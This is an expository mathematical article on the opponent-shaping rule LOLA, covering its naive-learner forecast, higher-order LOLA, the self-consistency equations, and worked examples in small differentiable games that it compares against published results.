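# LOLA's naive-learner assumption and consistent opponent shaping

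## LOLA and what it assumes about the other player

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) is a rule for training two or more machine-learning systems whose results depend on one another. Ordinary training treats everything outside the learner as a fixed environment. This assumption fails when the environment contains a second learner, because each learner's changes alter the problem the other is trying to solve. Under LOLA, each player predicts the other's next learning step and chooses its own step partly for its effect on that predicted step. This approach is generally called opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues proposed the rule in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) and presented it at a conference in Stockholm in July 2018. They use "opponent" for any other player, including one that a player would benefit from cooperating with, and the term is used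 the same way in later papers.

LOLA's forecast relies on a crude model of the other player as a naive learner, which follows the slope of its own loss and ignores the fact that others are learning too. The model is right when the other player is a naive learner, but wrong when both players use LOLA. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, still criticize all methods that differentiate through a co-player's assumed update for this inconsistency. Most of the theory about repairing it dates from 2018 to 2022. It is far from obvious that a repair should help, because LOLA's best-known successes came when two LOLA players played each other, even though their forecasts were wrong.

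### Differentiable games and naive learners

The setting is a *differentiable game*. Player 1 controls a vector of real numbers $\theta_1$ and tries to minimize a loss $L^1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, while player 2 controls $\theta_2$ and tries to minimize $L^2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. Both losses are twice differentiable. The numbers might be the weights of a neural network or the log-odds of cooperating in some situation. A "player" is just a vector and a rule for changing it, so what a player "expects" refers to a term in a formula.

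A rule that takes both players' current parameters and returns one player's next change is an *update function*. The simplest one is naive learning:

$$\Delta\theta_1=-\alpha\,\nabla_1 L^1(\theta_1,\theta_2),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=-\alpha\,\nabla_2 L^2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

Here $\nabla_1$ is the gradient with respect to $\theta_1$, $\alpha > 0$ is the learning rate, and the minus sign means that each player moves down the gradient of its own loss. Each player computes its step as if the other's parameters were fixed, but both update at the same time.

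This procedure usually finds a local minimum when there is a single loss, but with two losses it can fail even in tiny games. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) gives the example $L^1=xy$, $L^2=-xy$, where player 1 controls $x$ and player 2 controls $y$. A naive step takes $(x,y)$ to $(x-\alpha y,\;y+\alpha x)$, which multiplies the squared distance from the origin by $1+\alpha^2$. The players therefore spiral away from the origin, the game's only equilibrium, whatever the learning rate.

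To say where learning *ought* to stop, stack the two players' own gradients into one vector $\xi=(\nabla_1L^1,\nabla_2L^2)$ and differentiate again:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}\nabla_{11}L^1&\nabla_{12}L^1\\ \nabla_{21}L^2&\nabla_{22}L^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A *fixed point* is a point where $\xi=0$, so naive learners stay there. It is a *stable fixed point* (SFP) if $H$ is also positive semi-definite there, meaning $u^\top Hu\ge 0$ for every vector $u$. Letcher and colleagues prefer this to the more familiar Nash equilibrium, a point where neither player can gain by moving alone. They justify the choice with the game $L^1=L^2=xy$, where the origin is a Nash equilibrium even though both players could lower their losses without limit by moving in opposite directions. The origin is not an SFP, because $u^\top Hu=-2$ for $u=(1,-1)$.

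Whether a fixed point is stable depends only on the game, so a particular learning rule may not converge to a stable fixed point. In the spiralling game, $u^\top Hu$ is zero for every $u$, so the origin counts as stable even though naive learners move away from it.

### From the naive step to LOLA

A LOLA player 1 replaces its loss at the current parameters with its loss after the other player's next step:

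$$L^1(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2).$$

To use this it needs some formula for $\Delta\theta_2$, and LOLA supplies the naive one:

$$\Delta\theta_2=-\alpha\,\nabla_2L^2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

Only this line of the derivation uses the naive-learner assumption. Replacing its formula with a different one gives a different learning rule, which is how higher-order LOLA arises. In this line, $\alpha$ is the *look-ahead rate*, the step size that player 1 assumes player 2 will use. Foerster and colleagues kept it separate from the real learning rate, but here the two are equal.

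The forecast depends on $\theta_1$, because the slope of player 2's loss depends on where player 1 stands. Differentiating the new loss with respect to $\theta_1$ therefore takes the chain rule, and the result is the *exact LOLA* update:

$$\Delta\theta_1=-\alpha\Big[\nabla_1L^1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)+(\nabla_1\Delta\theta_2)^\top\nabla_2L^1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)\Big].$$

The first term is player 1's ordinary gradient, evaluated at the parameters it expects player 2 to have after its step. The second term multiplies how much a small change in $\theta_1$ would change player 2's step by how much player 1 gains or loses when $\theta_2$ changes.

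The original paper took a shortcut. For a small step, $L^1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$ is roughly $L^1+(\nabla_2L^1)^\top\Delta\theta_2$, with everything evaluated at the current parameters. Differentiating this approximation gives the *Taylor LOLA* update, which has three terms:

$$\Delta\theta_1=-\alpha\Big[\underbrace{\nabla_1L^1}_{\text{own gradient}}+\underbrace{\nabla_{12}L^1\,\Delta\theta_2}_{\text{anticipation}}+\underbrace{(\nabla_1\Delta\theta_2)^\top\nabla_2L^1}_{\text{shaping}}\Big].$$

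A naive learner follows only its own gradient. The anticipation term corrects that gradient for the other player's expected move. The shaping term, which is unique to LOLA, is the only one meant to change what the other player does.

Foerster and colleagues in fact dropped the anticipation term, on the ground that LOLA "focuses on this shaping of the learning direction of the opponent", and left its effect to future work. It came back soon. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, built a gradient estimator that can differentiate the loss after the anticipated step directly from sampled play, so the term is present automatically. Letcher and colleagues restored it by hand and made it central to their convergence proofs. The labels "exact" and "Taylor" follow Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*. (The 2018 results tables also have a row marked "LOLA-Ex", but there it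 means the Taylor rule computed with exact derivatives instead of sampled ones.)

LOLA also assumes that player 2's step responds to the change player 1 is currently making, because player 1 differentiates through $\Delta\theta_2$. But both players update simultaneously, so player 2 can respond only on its next step. Letcher (2018) points out in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games* that the assumption is false even against a true naive learner, though it is a decent approximation when steps are small. Holding the forecast of player 2's step constant while differentiating removes both the assumption and the shaping term. This leaves player 1's own gradient plus anticipation, an older rule that Letcher calls LookAhead.

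### Two LOLA players in one game

When both players use LOLA, the forecast is wrong on each side. Player 1 expects $-\alpha\nabla_2L^2$. If player 2 is a Taylor LOLA player, swapping the labels in the update above shows what it really does:

$$\Delta\theta_2^{\text{real}}=-\alpha\nabla_2L^2+\alpha^2\,\nabla_{21}L^2\,\nabla_1L^1+\alpha^2\,\nabla_{21}L^1\,\nabla_1L^2.$$

Player 1's forecast leaves out the last two terms, which are player 2's own anticipation and attempt at shaping. Letcher's thesis calls the naive assumption "false in self-play", and Willi and colleagues start from the same observation.

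A small game makes the gap concrete. Letcher and colleagues devised the *Tandem game*, in which two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push on the pedals with forces $x$ and $y$:

$$L^1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad L^2=(x+y)^2-2y.$$

The squared term penalizes the players for working against each other, and the linear terms reward each for pedalling forwards. Each player's gradient of its own loss is $2(x+y-1)$, so the fixed points form the line $x+y=1$. Every entry of the matrix $H$ is 2, so $u^\top Hu=2(u_1+u_2)^2\ge0$ and every point on the line is stable. The losses there are $1-2x$ and $2x-1$, which sum to zero.

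Now start both players at $x=y=0$ with $\alpha=0.1$. The naive step at that point is $-0.1\times(-2)=0.2$, so each expects the other to move forward by 0.2. To find what an exact LOLA player does, write $s=x+y$. Player 1 forecasts that player 2 will move by $-2\alpha(s-1)$, which brings the sum to $(1-2\alpha)s+2\alpha$. It therefore minimises

$$\big((1-2\alpha)s+2\alpha\big)^2-2x,$$

whose slope in $x$ is $2(1-2\alpha)\big((1-2\alpha)s+2\alpha\big)-2$. At the origin that is $2\times0.8\times0.2-2=-1.68$, and the step is 0.168. By symmetry player 2 also moves 0.168. Each forecast is too large by 0.032.

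Most of that error comes from anticipation, which cuts the step from 0.2 to 0.16. Shaping then adds back 0.008. On the line of stable fixed points the balance is different, as the same arithmetic at $x=y=0.5$ shows:

| | Step at (0, 0) | Step at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| What each player expects (a naive step) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Exact LOLA | 0.168 | 0.04 |
| Taylor LOLA, all three terms | 0.16 | 0.04 |
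| Taylor LOLA without anticipation, as in 2018 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The 2018 version matches the forecast at the origin only by coincidence, because its shaping term is proportional to $x+y$, which is zero there. At the fixed point, each player expects the other to stay still, but both move forward by 0.04, and this time the error comes entirely from shaping.

Player 1's forecast is also wrong about how strongly player 2 responds to player 1's moves, and the shaping term depends directly on that response. Player 1 assumes that player 2's step will shrink by $2\alpha=0.2$ for every unit player 1 moves forward. If player 2 is an exact LOLA player, differentiating its true update shows that its step shrinks by $2\alpha(1-2\alpha)^2=0.128$, about a third less than player 1 assumes.

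At $x=y=0.5$, both losses are zero. Player 1 moves to 0.54, expecting player 2 to reduce $y$ by 0.008, which would lower player 1's loss to about −0.015. A naive learner makes this reduction one turn late, so player 1's loss first rises to 0.0016, then falls to about −0.015 if player 1 stays at 0.54. If player 2 also uses LOLA, both players move to 0.54 and both losses rise to 0.086. Letcher's thesis attributed this kind of mutual overreaching partly to the naive assumption, a hypothesis that nobody tested properly until 2022.

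The effect of the forecast error depends on the look-ahead rate $\alpha$. The error grows like $\alpha^2$ and is multiplied by another factor of $\alpha$ in player 1's update, so it changes that update by order $\alpha^3$, while the shaping term is of order $\alpha^2$. When the rate is very small, neither the error nor the shaping term has much effect, and LOLA is almost the same as naive learning. Letcher notes that practitioners may want to set the assumed rate high, say to 1, to prevent this. But a rate high enough for shaping to make a difference can also make the forecast error significant.

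### What LOLA achieved with a false forecast

The main evidence for LOLA comes from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and mutual defection gives each −2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but in a long series a player can do well with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Foerster and colleagues described each policy by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, and trained pairs of players 50 times.

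In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended with an average reward of −1.98 per round, close to permanent defection. Two LOLA players averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the naive pair. With sampled gradients instead of exact ones, the LOLA players averaged −1.17 and played tit-for-tat 66.4% of the time. In iterated matching pennies, a game of pure conflict whose only equilibrium is to play heads half the time, LOLA players reached that equilibrium in 98.8% of cases and naive learners in none.

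In a separate comparison in the same paper, a LOLA player averaged −1.28 against a naive learner, the one case in which its model of the other player is true. The naive learner averaged −1.54. Two LOLA players, each with a false model of the other, averaged −1.04 apiece. LOLA therefore did worse when its model was accurate. This doesn't prove that a false model helps, because a LOLA opponent also does some shaping of its own, which changes the game in ways that have nothing to do with accuracy.

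The result has held up, within limits. Letcher and colleagues ran LOLA with the anticipation term restored and again got mostly tit-for-tat, while LookAhead, which anticipates without shaping, mostly defected. So the cooperation comes from the shaping term, which depends most on the model of how the other player responds. The DiCE version of LOLA also reproduced the cooperation, using batches of 64 sampled games instead of the about 4,000 that the original method needed.

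Other changes can stop LOLA from learning to cooperate. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) kept the same game but replaced the table of five probabilities with a neural network, and LOLA often learned to defect unconditionally. Even a linear change of coordinates on the original five parameters stopped it from learning tit-for-tat. Willi and colleagues found that at a low look-ahead rate every algorithm they tried ended in mutual defection.

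Each of these failures can be explained without the false forecast, and the successes occurred despite it. A player with an accurate forecast would expect the other player to yield by a different amount, so it would shape differently. The 2018 results don't show whether it would still learn tit-for-tat.

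## Higher-order LOLA and when it settles

LOLA's forecast enters the rule through a single line, so the obvious fix when the other player also uses LOLA is to change that line to assume a LOLA opponent. Foerster and colleagues suggested this in the original paper and called it *higher-order LOLA*, with the ordinary rule as first order. But if both players upgrade, each assumes a first-order opponent and faces a second-order one. If both then move to third order, each assumes a second-order opponent and faces a third-order one. Whether this process settles depends on whether the successive corrections get smaller.

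### The recursion

Willi and colleagues write $h_1^n$ and $h_2^n$ for the two players' updates at order $n$ and define each order from the one before:

$$h_1^{n+1}=-\alpha\,\nabla_1\big[L^1(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+h_2^{n})\big],\qquad h_2^{n+1}=-\alpha\,\nabla_2\big[L^2(\theta_1+h_1^{n},\;\theta_2)\big].$$

The recursion starts from $h_1^{-1}=h_2^{-1}=0$, where each player assumes the opponent doesn't move. Substituting this into the right-hand side gives order 0, which is naive learning. Substituting naive learning gives order 1, which is exact LOLA, and so on.

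Each higher order requires one more derivative, because the gradient in the first equation also acts on $h_2^n$, which depends on $\theta_1$. By the chain rule, the new update contains $\nabla_1h_2^n$. The naive step uses first derivatives of the losses, LOLA uses second derivatives, and order $n$ uses derivatives up to order $n+1$. Foerster and colleagues found third derivatives manageable when they could write down the expected reward exactly, but too noisy to estimate well from sampled play. Willi and colleagues say in their conference slides that taking $n$ to infinity would require arbitrarily high derivatives.

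When two players of order $n$ meet, each assumes the other will update by $h^{n-1}$, but the other updates by $h^n$. The prediction error is the difference between the two, so it vanishes as $n$ grows if the sequence converges. Willi and colleagues call the limit infinite-order LOLA when it exists, and prove that under mild conditions it satisfies their consistency equations.

"Settling" here refers to the convergence of the sequence of update functions, before anyone has played. Whether the players' parameters converge once they use one of those functions is a separate question.

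### The 2018 test for an arms race

Foerster and colleagues had a more competitive worry. If LOLA can exploit a naive learner, perhaps a second-order player can exploit LOLA, and a third-order player can exploit that, in which case nobody has a reason to stop at order 1. They tested the first rung of this ladder in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with exact gradients and a step size of 0.5. The average reward per round to the player named on the left was:

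| | against naive | against LOLA | against second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second order | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

Against a LOLA player, LOLA scores −1.04 a round and second-order LOLA scores −1.17, even though the second-order player is the one that models its opponent correctly. The LOLA opponent also scores 0.10 less than it would against another LOLA player. Second-order LOLA does worse than LOLA against a naive learner too, though there its model is wrong. Among these three rules, LOLA is therefore the best response to a LOLA player, and Foerster and colleagues took this as encouraging evidence that a pair of LOLA players is stable.

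The table also gives some evidence on whether cooperation survives an accurate forecast. Scores of −1.14 and −1.17 are much closer to the −1 of constant cooperation than to the −2 of constant defection, but only one player in that pair has an accurate forecast. The table has no result for two second-order players. If they each scored better than −1.14, neither would have a reason to go back to LOLA, and the three rules would have two stable pairings.

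A result from one game at one step size is enough to refute the idea that a higher order always wins. It can't rule out an arms race, because the size of every higher-order correction depends on the step size, and a different game changes the corrections themselves. The paper gives no spread for these averages. In its main experiment, 50 pairs of LOLA players had a standard deviation of 0.19. If the same spread and number of runs applied here, the standard error would be about 0.03. The loss of 0.13 would then be real, while the difference between −1.14 and −1.17 could easily be noise.

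The test also considered only opponents that move to higher orders of LOLA. Foerster and colleagues expected that an adversary using a broader kind of search might beat LOLA. Something like this happened later. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) notes that Model-Free Opponent Shaping, a 2022 method that learns to influence another player over many of that player's updates instead of one, outperformed LOLA agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. So LOLA's stability against second-order LOLA doesn't extend to opponent-shaping methods in general.

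### The Tandem game, order by order

The recursion can be worked out by hand for the Tandem game, where $L^1=(x+y)^2-2x$ and $L^2=(x+y)^2-2y$. Willi and colleagues did this for $\alpha=1$. Their paper does not cover the general case, but it follows from the same definitions in a few lines.

Write $s=x+y$, and suppose that at order $n$ both players' updates have the form $a_ns+c_n$. The naive step does, since it equals $-2\alpha s+2\alpha$. A player 1 of the next order expects player 2's step to bring the sum to $s+a_ns+c_n$. With $u_n=1+a_n$ this is $u_ns+c_n$, so player 1 minimizes

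$$(u_ns+c_n)^2-2x.$$

The slope in $x$ is $2u_n(u_ns+c_n)-2$, and multiplying by $-\alpha$ gives the new update:

$$h^{n+1}=-2\alpha u_n^2\,s+2\alpha-2\alpha u_nc_n.$$

This has the same form again, and by symmetry player 2 arrives at the same expression. Reading off the coefficients:

$$u_{n+1}=1-2\alpha u_n^2,\qquad c_{n+1}=2\alpha-2\alpha u_nc_n,\qquad u_{-1}=1,\;c_{-1}=0.$$

If player 1 pushes forward by one unit, it expects player 2 to hold back by $1-u_n$, so $u_n$ is the share of the push that player 1 expects to remain. The recursion for $u$ explains why the orders overshoot. A player who expects its pushes to remain must account for the squared penalty, so it holds back a lot when the other player pushes. A player one order higher anticipates this, so it expects its pushes to be mostly cancelled and holds back less.

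At $\alpha=0.1$ the overshooting dies out fast:

| Order | Step it expects from the other at (0, 0) | Step it takes at (0, 0) | How much it holds back per unit of the other's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 (LOLA) | 0.2 | 0.168 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 0.1707 | 0.152 |
| 3 | 0.1707 | 0.1711 | 0.144 |
| Limit | 0.1708 | 0.1708 | 0.146 |

LOLA's forecast at the origin was off by 0.032. Second-order LOLA's forecast is off by less than 0.003, and third-order LOLA's by less than 0.0004. Moving from LOLA to second-order LOLA removes most of the error, at least when the rate is this low.

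For which rates does this work? If $u$ settles, it settles at a value satisfying $2\alpha u^2+u-1=0$, and the relevant root is

$$u^*=\frac{\sqrt{1+8\alpha}-1}{4\alpha}.$$

Near $u^*$, each new order multiplies a small error in $u$ by the slope of the map, $-4\alpha u^*=1-\sqrt{1+8\alpha}$. The error shrinks when the slope's absolute value is below 1, which means $\sqrt{1+8\alpha}<2$, or $\alpha<3/8$. The constant term $c$ has a multiplier half as large, so it settles whenever $u$ does.

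That argument is local, so it proves convergence only if $u$ gets close to $u^*$. To cover a sequence starting from $u=1$, we can use the fact that $u\mapsto1-2\alpha u^2$ is the quadratic map, a rescaled version of the logistic map from population biology. By a classical theorem, the path from this map's turning point, $u=0$, converges to an attracting point or cycle if there is one. The map sends $u=0$ to $u=1$, so the sequence starting from $u=1$ converges to the same point or cycle.

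The same theory also covers higher rates. Between 3/8 and 5/8, the orders end up alternating between two different updates. At higher rates still, they cycle through four updates, then eight and more. From about 0.70 the sequence is mostly irregular, and above 1 it diverges to infinity.

The case $\alpha=1/2$ is the easiest one to picture. Here $u_{n+1}=1-u_n^2$, which flips between 0 and 1, and the updates are:

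- order 0: $1-s$
- orders 1, 3, 5 and so on: $1$
- orders 2, 4, 6 and so on: $-s$

A LOLA player at this rate expects the naive opponent to cancel its push completely. Pushing then seems to have no downside, so the player moves forward by 1 from any position. A second-order player expects an opponent who pushes by 1 and can't be influenced, so its best response is to give way with a step of $-s$. A third-order player expects an opponent who gives way, so it pushes again. Although each order responds correctly to the one below, raising the order brings a player no closer to predicting an opponent like itself.

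At $\alpha=1$ the failure looks different. The first pass takes $u$ from 1 to −1, where it stays, because $1-2(-1)^2=-1$. The constant term then obeys $c_{n+1}=2+2c_n$ and goes 2, 6, 14, 30, roughly doubling each time. The update at order $n$ is

$$h^n=2^{n+2}-2(1+x+y),$$

which is the formula Willi and colleagues prove in an appendix to show that higher-order LOLA need not converge. (Their base case drops a minus sign, which doesn't affect the result.) From order 1 on, each player expects the other to charge forward, but to fall back by two units for every extra unit it pushes itself. Pushing harder then looks like a way to bring the sum *down*, so each order takes the charge further.

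A self-predicting update still exists at high rates, but the recursion never reaches it. The equation for $u^*$ has a solution for every positive $\alpha$; at $\alpha=1$ it is $u^*=1/2$.

### Checking the published losses

Willi and colleagues measured each order's inconsistency using a *consistency loss*, which compares the update a player makes with the update it would make if it correctly forecast the other player's step. For order $n$, the second update is the one made by order $n+1$, so the loss depends only on the difference between neighbouring orders. They averaged it over 1,000 random points with $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1.

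That makes their Tandem results a good test of the algebra. Over this region $x+y$ averages 0 and its square averages 2/3. Squaring the difference, adding the two players' shares and dividing by $\alpha^2$ gives

$$\frac{2}{\alpha^2}\Big[\tfrac23(u_n-u_{n+1})^2+(c_n-c_{n+1})^2\Big].$$

| α | Order 1, predicted / published | Order 2, predicted / published as "HOLA3" | Order 6, predicted / published |
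|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 128 / 128.0 | 512 / 512 | 131,072 / 131,072 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 / 12.81 | 13.3 / 14.05 | 13.3 / 12.35 |
| 0.3 | 2.54 / 2.61 | 2.09 / 2.05 | 0.59 / 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.079 / 0.08 | 0.009 / 0.009 | 0.000002 / 0.000002 |

The agreement at $\alpha=1$ is exact because the gap is the same at every point, so there is no sampling noise. At $\alpha=0.5$ the prediction is 13.3 at every order from 1 up, because the same two updates keep alternating. The published figures scatter around 13.3 about as much as expected for 1,000 points, where the standard error is roughly 0.46. The furthest figure is about two standard errors away.

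Willi and colleagues describe the figures as the logarithm of the squared loss, but the figures fit the squared loss itself, divided by $\alpha^2$. Comparing gradients before multiplying them by the learning rate would give this result. The column labelled third order fits second order; true third-order values would be 2,048 at $\alpha=1$ and 1.54 at $\alpha=0.3$. Counting naive learning as order 1 wouldn't explain the label, because the sixth-order column does fit order 6.

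The labels don't affect the paper's conclusion that a higher order gives a more consistent update only below a rate that depends on the game. In the Tandem game that rate is 3/8. The published losses fit this, since they fall as the order increases when the rate is 0.3 but not when it is 0.5.

### The Hamiltonian and Balduzzi games

The same paper runs the recursion on two more polynomial games. One, the *Hamiltonian game*, is the spiralling game $L^1=xy$, $L^2=-xy$. The name comes from *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018), which defined Hamiltonian games as those in which the matrix $H$ is antisymmetric. Such games obey a conservation law like that of energy in mechanics. Here the conserved quantity is the distance from the origin, so players taking infinitely small naive steps would circle forever instead of spiralling outwards.

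The *Balduzzi game* adds a weak pull towards the origin to a much stronger rotation:

$$L^1=\tfrac12x^2+10xy,\qquad L^2=\tfrac12y^2-10xy.$$

One calculation covers both. Take $L^1=\tfrac p2x^2+qxy$ and $L^2=\tfrac p2y^2-qxy$, with $p=0$, $q=1$ for the Hamiltonian game and $p=1$, $q=10$ for the Balduzzi game. The updates at every order have the form $h_1=ax+by$ and $h_2=ay-bx$. Substituting $h_2$ into player 1's loss gives

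$$\tfrac p2x^2+qx\,(y+a_ny-b_nx),$$

and differentiating with respect to $x$ and multiplying by $-\alpha$ gives

$$a_{n+1}=-\alpha p+2\alpha q\,b_n,\qquad b_{n+1}=-\alpha q\,(1+a_n).$$

There are no squares this time, because each player's loss is linear in the other's parameter. (For the same reason, exact and Taylor LOLA coincide in these games.) Applying the recursion twice multiplies any error by $-2\alpha^2q^2$, wherever it started. The orders therefore settle when $2\alpha^2q^2<1$, that is, when

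$$\alpha<\frac{1}{q\sqrt2}.$$

This threshold is about 0.707 for the Hamiltonian game and 0.071 for the Balduzzi game. The weak pull $p$ does not affect it. Above the threshold, the updates grow without bound, unlike in the Tandem game, which shows bounded cycling between 3/8 and 1.

Willi and colleagues put both thresholds lower: between 0.1 and 0.4 for the Hamiltonian game and around 0.02 for the Balduzzi game. Their Hamiltonian figure appears to come from a mix-up in the data. For that game the recursion predicts a first-order loss of $\tfrac83\alpha^4$, on the same scale as before. Here is the published first-order column beside the predictions for each game:

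| α | Published as Hamiltonian | Predicted, Hamiltonian | Predicted, Tandem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.99 | 1.75 | 6.80 |
| 0.5 | 12.67 | 0.17 | 13.3 |
| 0.4 | 5.78 | 0.07 | 6.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.007 |

Four of the five rows belong to the Tandem game. The higher-order columns also support this. For example, at $\alpha=0.5$ the Hamiltonian loss should fall to 0.04 at order 3 and 0.01 at order 6, but the published values are 13.77 and 13.00. Someone reading Tandem data would place the threshold "between 0.1 and 0.4", since its true value in that game is 0.375. Only the row at 0.05 seems to describe the Hamiltonian game, and it is too far below either game's threshold to help locate one.

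The Balduzzi figures are sound, but they contradict the accompanying text. At $\alpha=0.05$, the published losses for orders 1, 3 and 6 are about 20, 4.01 and 1.03, against predictions of 16.8, 4.2 and 1.04. The losses still fall as the order increases, even though this rate is more than twice the threshold given in the text. At $\alpha=0.1$, they rise from about 300 to 20,000, also as predicted. The paper reports a sixth-order loss of 0.01 at $\alpha=0.03$, where the prediction is 0.0008, but the loss still falls with order at that rate, so the discrepancy doesn't change where the threshold lies.

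The 0.02 may instead be the learning rate above which naive *players* stop converging. A naive step in the Balduzzi game multiplies the squared distance from the origin by $(1-\alpha)^2+100\alpha^2$, which is below 1 only when $\alpha<2/101$, or about 0.0198. This illustrates Balduzzi and colleagues' warning that rotational forces require very small learning rates. It is unclear whether the text confuses this threshold with the one for the hierarchy of update functions or the match is a coincidence. Either way, at $\alpha=0.05$ naive learners diverge, while the hierarchy built on them converges.

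The thresholds 0.375, 0.707 and 0.071 are similar once scaled by how strongly the players interact. When one player moves by a unit, the other's naive step changes by $2\alpha$ in the Tandem game, $\alpha$ in the Hamiltonian game and $10\alpha$ in the Balduzzi game. At the thresholds, these changes are 0.75, 0.71 and 0.71. Three quadratic games are not enough to establish a general rule, and there is no reason to expect the same number in games with more complicated losses. But the pattern weakens the case for higher-order LOLA as a repair, because shaping exploits this same response. In these games, the recursion breaks down once a player expects its own move to shift the other's next step by about three quarters of the move's size.

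## The self-consistency condition

Higher-order LOLA reaches an update that predicts itself only if the orders settle. Willi and colleagues skip the climb and write down what such an update would have to satisfy. Two update functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are *consistent* if, for all values of the parameters,

$$f_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)=-\alpha\,\nabla_1\big[L^1(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+f_2(\theta_1,\theta_2))\big],$$
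$$f_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)=-\alpha\,\nabla_2\big[L^2(\theta_1+f_1(\theta_1,\theta_2),\;\theta_2)\big].$$

In words, player 1 takes the exact LOLA step assuming that its opponent moves by $f_2$, which is how the opponent actually moves. The same holds with the players swapped. The definition no longer includes the naive step.

The right-hand sides also define an operator, $\Psi$, which takes a pair of update functions and returns the LOLA response to each. It maps the updates of order $n$ to those of order $n+1$. A consistent pair is one that $\Psi$ leaves unchanged, $\Psi(f)=f$. This fixed point is a pair of update functions, unlike a fixed point of the game, which is a point where the parameters stop changing.

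Consistency is a property of the pair of update functions $(f_1, f_2)$. If a player uses $f_1$ against a naive learner, or against a learner whose update function comes from a different consistent pair, its model of the opponent is wrong, just as LOLA's is when the opponent is not a naive learner.

### Why nobody can solve it one point at a time

It is tempting to fix the current parameters and solve two equations for two unknown steps. The chain rule shows why that fails:

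$$f_1=-\alpha\Big[\nabla_1L^1(\theta_1,\theta_2+f_2)+(\nabla_1f_2)^\top\,\nabla_2L^1(\theta_1,\theta_2+f_2)\Big].$$

Player 1's step depends on player 2's step and on $\nabla_1f_2$, the rate at which player 2's step changes with $\theta_1$. Without this shaping term, the equations would be purely algebraic at each point.

The Tandem game shows what the extra unknown does. Suppose both riders use the same function $f$ of the sum $s=x+y$. Both equations then reduce to

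$$f=-2\alpha\big[(1+f')(s+f)-1\big].$$

At $\alpha=1$ and $s=0$ this gives $f(0)=2/(3+2f'(0))$. A slope of 0 makes the step 2/3, a slope of −1/2 makes it 1, and a slope of −2 makes it −2. The slope depends on the steps at neighbouring points, which depend on the slopes there, and so on across the whole parameter space.

The self-consistency condition is therefore a system of partial differential equations. The unknowns are functions of both players' parameters, and the equations multiply these functions by their own derivatives. A differential equation usually needs an initial or boundary condition to have a unique solution, and a game has neither. This is the main reason to expect several solutions, though no general theorem guarantees that even one exists.

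### Infinite-order LOLA is consistent

If the higher orders do settle, their limit is a solution. Write $h^n$ for the pair of updates at order $n$ and $h$ for the limit. The proof that Willi and colleagues give splits the gap between $\Psi(h)$ and $h$ into three parts:

$$\|\Psi(h)-h\|\le\|\Psi(h)-\Psi(h^n)\|+\|h^{n+1}-h^n\|+\|h^n-h\|.$$

Since $\Psi(h^n)=h^{n+1}$, the middle part compares neighbouring terms of a convergent sequence, which get arbitrarily close, so it shrinks to zero. The last part shrinks to zero by the definition of a limit. The left-hand side doesn't depend on $n$, so it must be zero if the first part also shrinks to zero.

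$\Psi(h^n)$ contains $\nabla_1h_2^n$, so the proof needs these derivatives to converge to the derivative of the limit. Convergence of the updates doesn't guarantee this. For example, the functions $\sin(nx)/n$ shrink to zero everywhere as $n$ grows, but their slope at $x=0$ is always 1. If a sequence of updates behaved like this, the updates would converge, but the derivatives describing how each player's update responds to the other's parameters would not approach those of the limit. Willi and colleagues therefore assume that both the updates and the relevant derivatives converge.

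The assumption adds no restriction in the quadratic games of the previous section, because every order is a linear function and the slopes converge when the functions do. It could matter for neural networks, where nobody has checked whether it holds.

The converse is false. As we saw in the Tandem game at $\alpha=1$, a consistent pair need not be the limit of higher-order LOLA.

### Too many solutions

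Willi and colleagues give two of them. At $\alpha=1$, both riders can use

$$f=-2(x+y+1)\qquad\text{or both can use}\qquad f=-\tfrac12(x+y-2).$$

We can check the first solution by adding player 2's step $f$ to the sum $s$. Player 1 expects the new sum to be $s+f=-(s+2)$, so it minimises $(s+2)^2-2x$. The slope in $x$ is $2(s+2)-2$, and its negative is $-2(s+1)$, the function we started with. With the second solution, player 1 expects a sum of $\tfrac12(s+2)$ and minimises $\tfrac14(s+2)^2-2x$. The slope is $\tfrac12(s+2)-2$, and its negative is $-\tfrac12(s-2)$, again the function we started with. Player 2's equation also holds by symmetry.

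For other rates, set the recursion from the previous section equal to itself. The result is

$$f=(u-1)(x+y)+2\alpha u,\qquad u=\frac{-1\pm\sqrt{1+8\alpha}}{4\alpha}.$$

The coefficients for $x$ and $y$ look different in the published formula, but they reduce to the same number. As before, $u$ is the share of a push that a player expects to remain after the other player responds.

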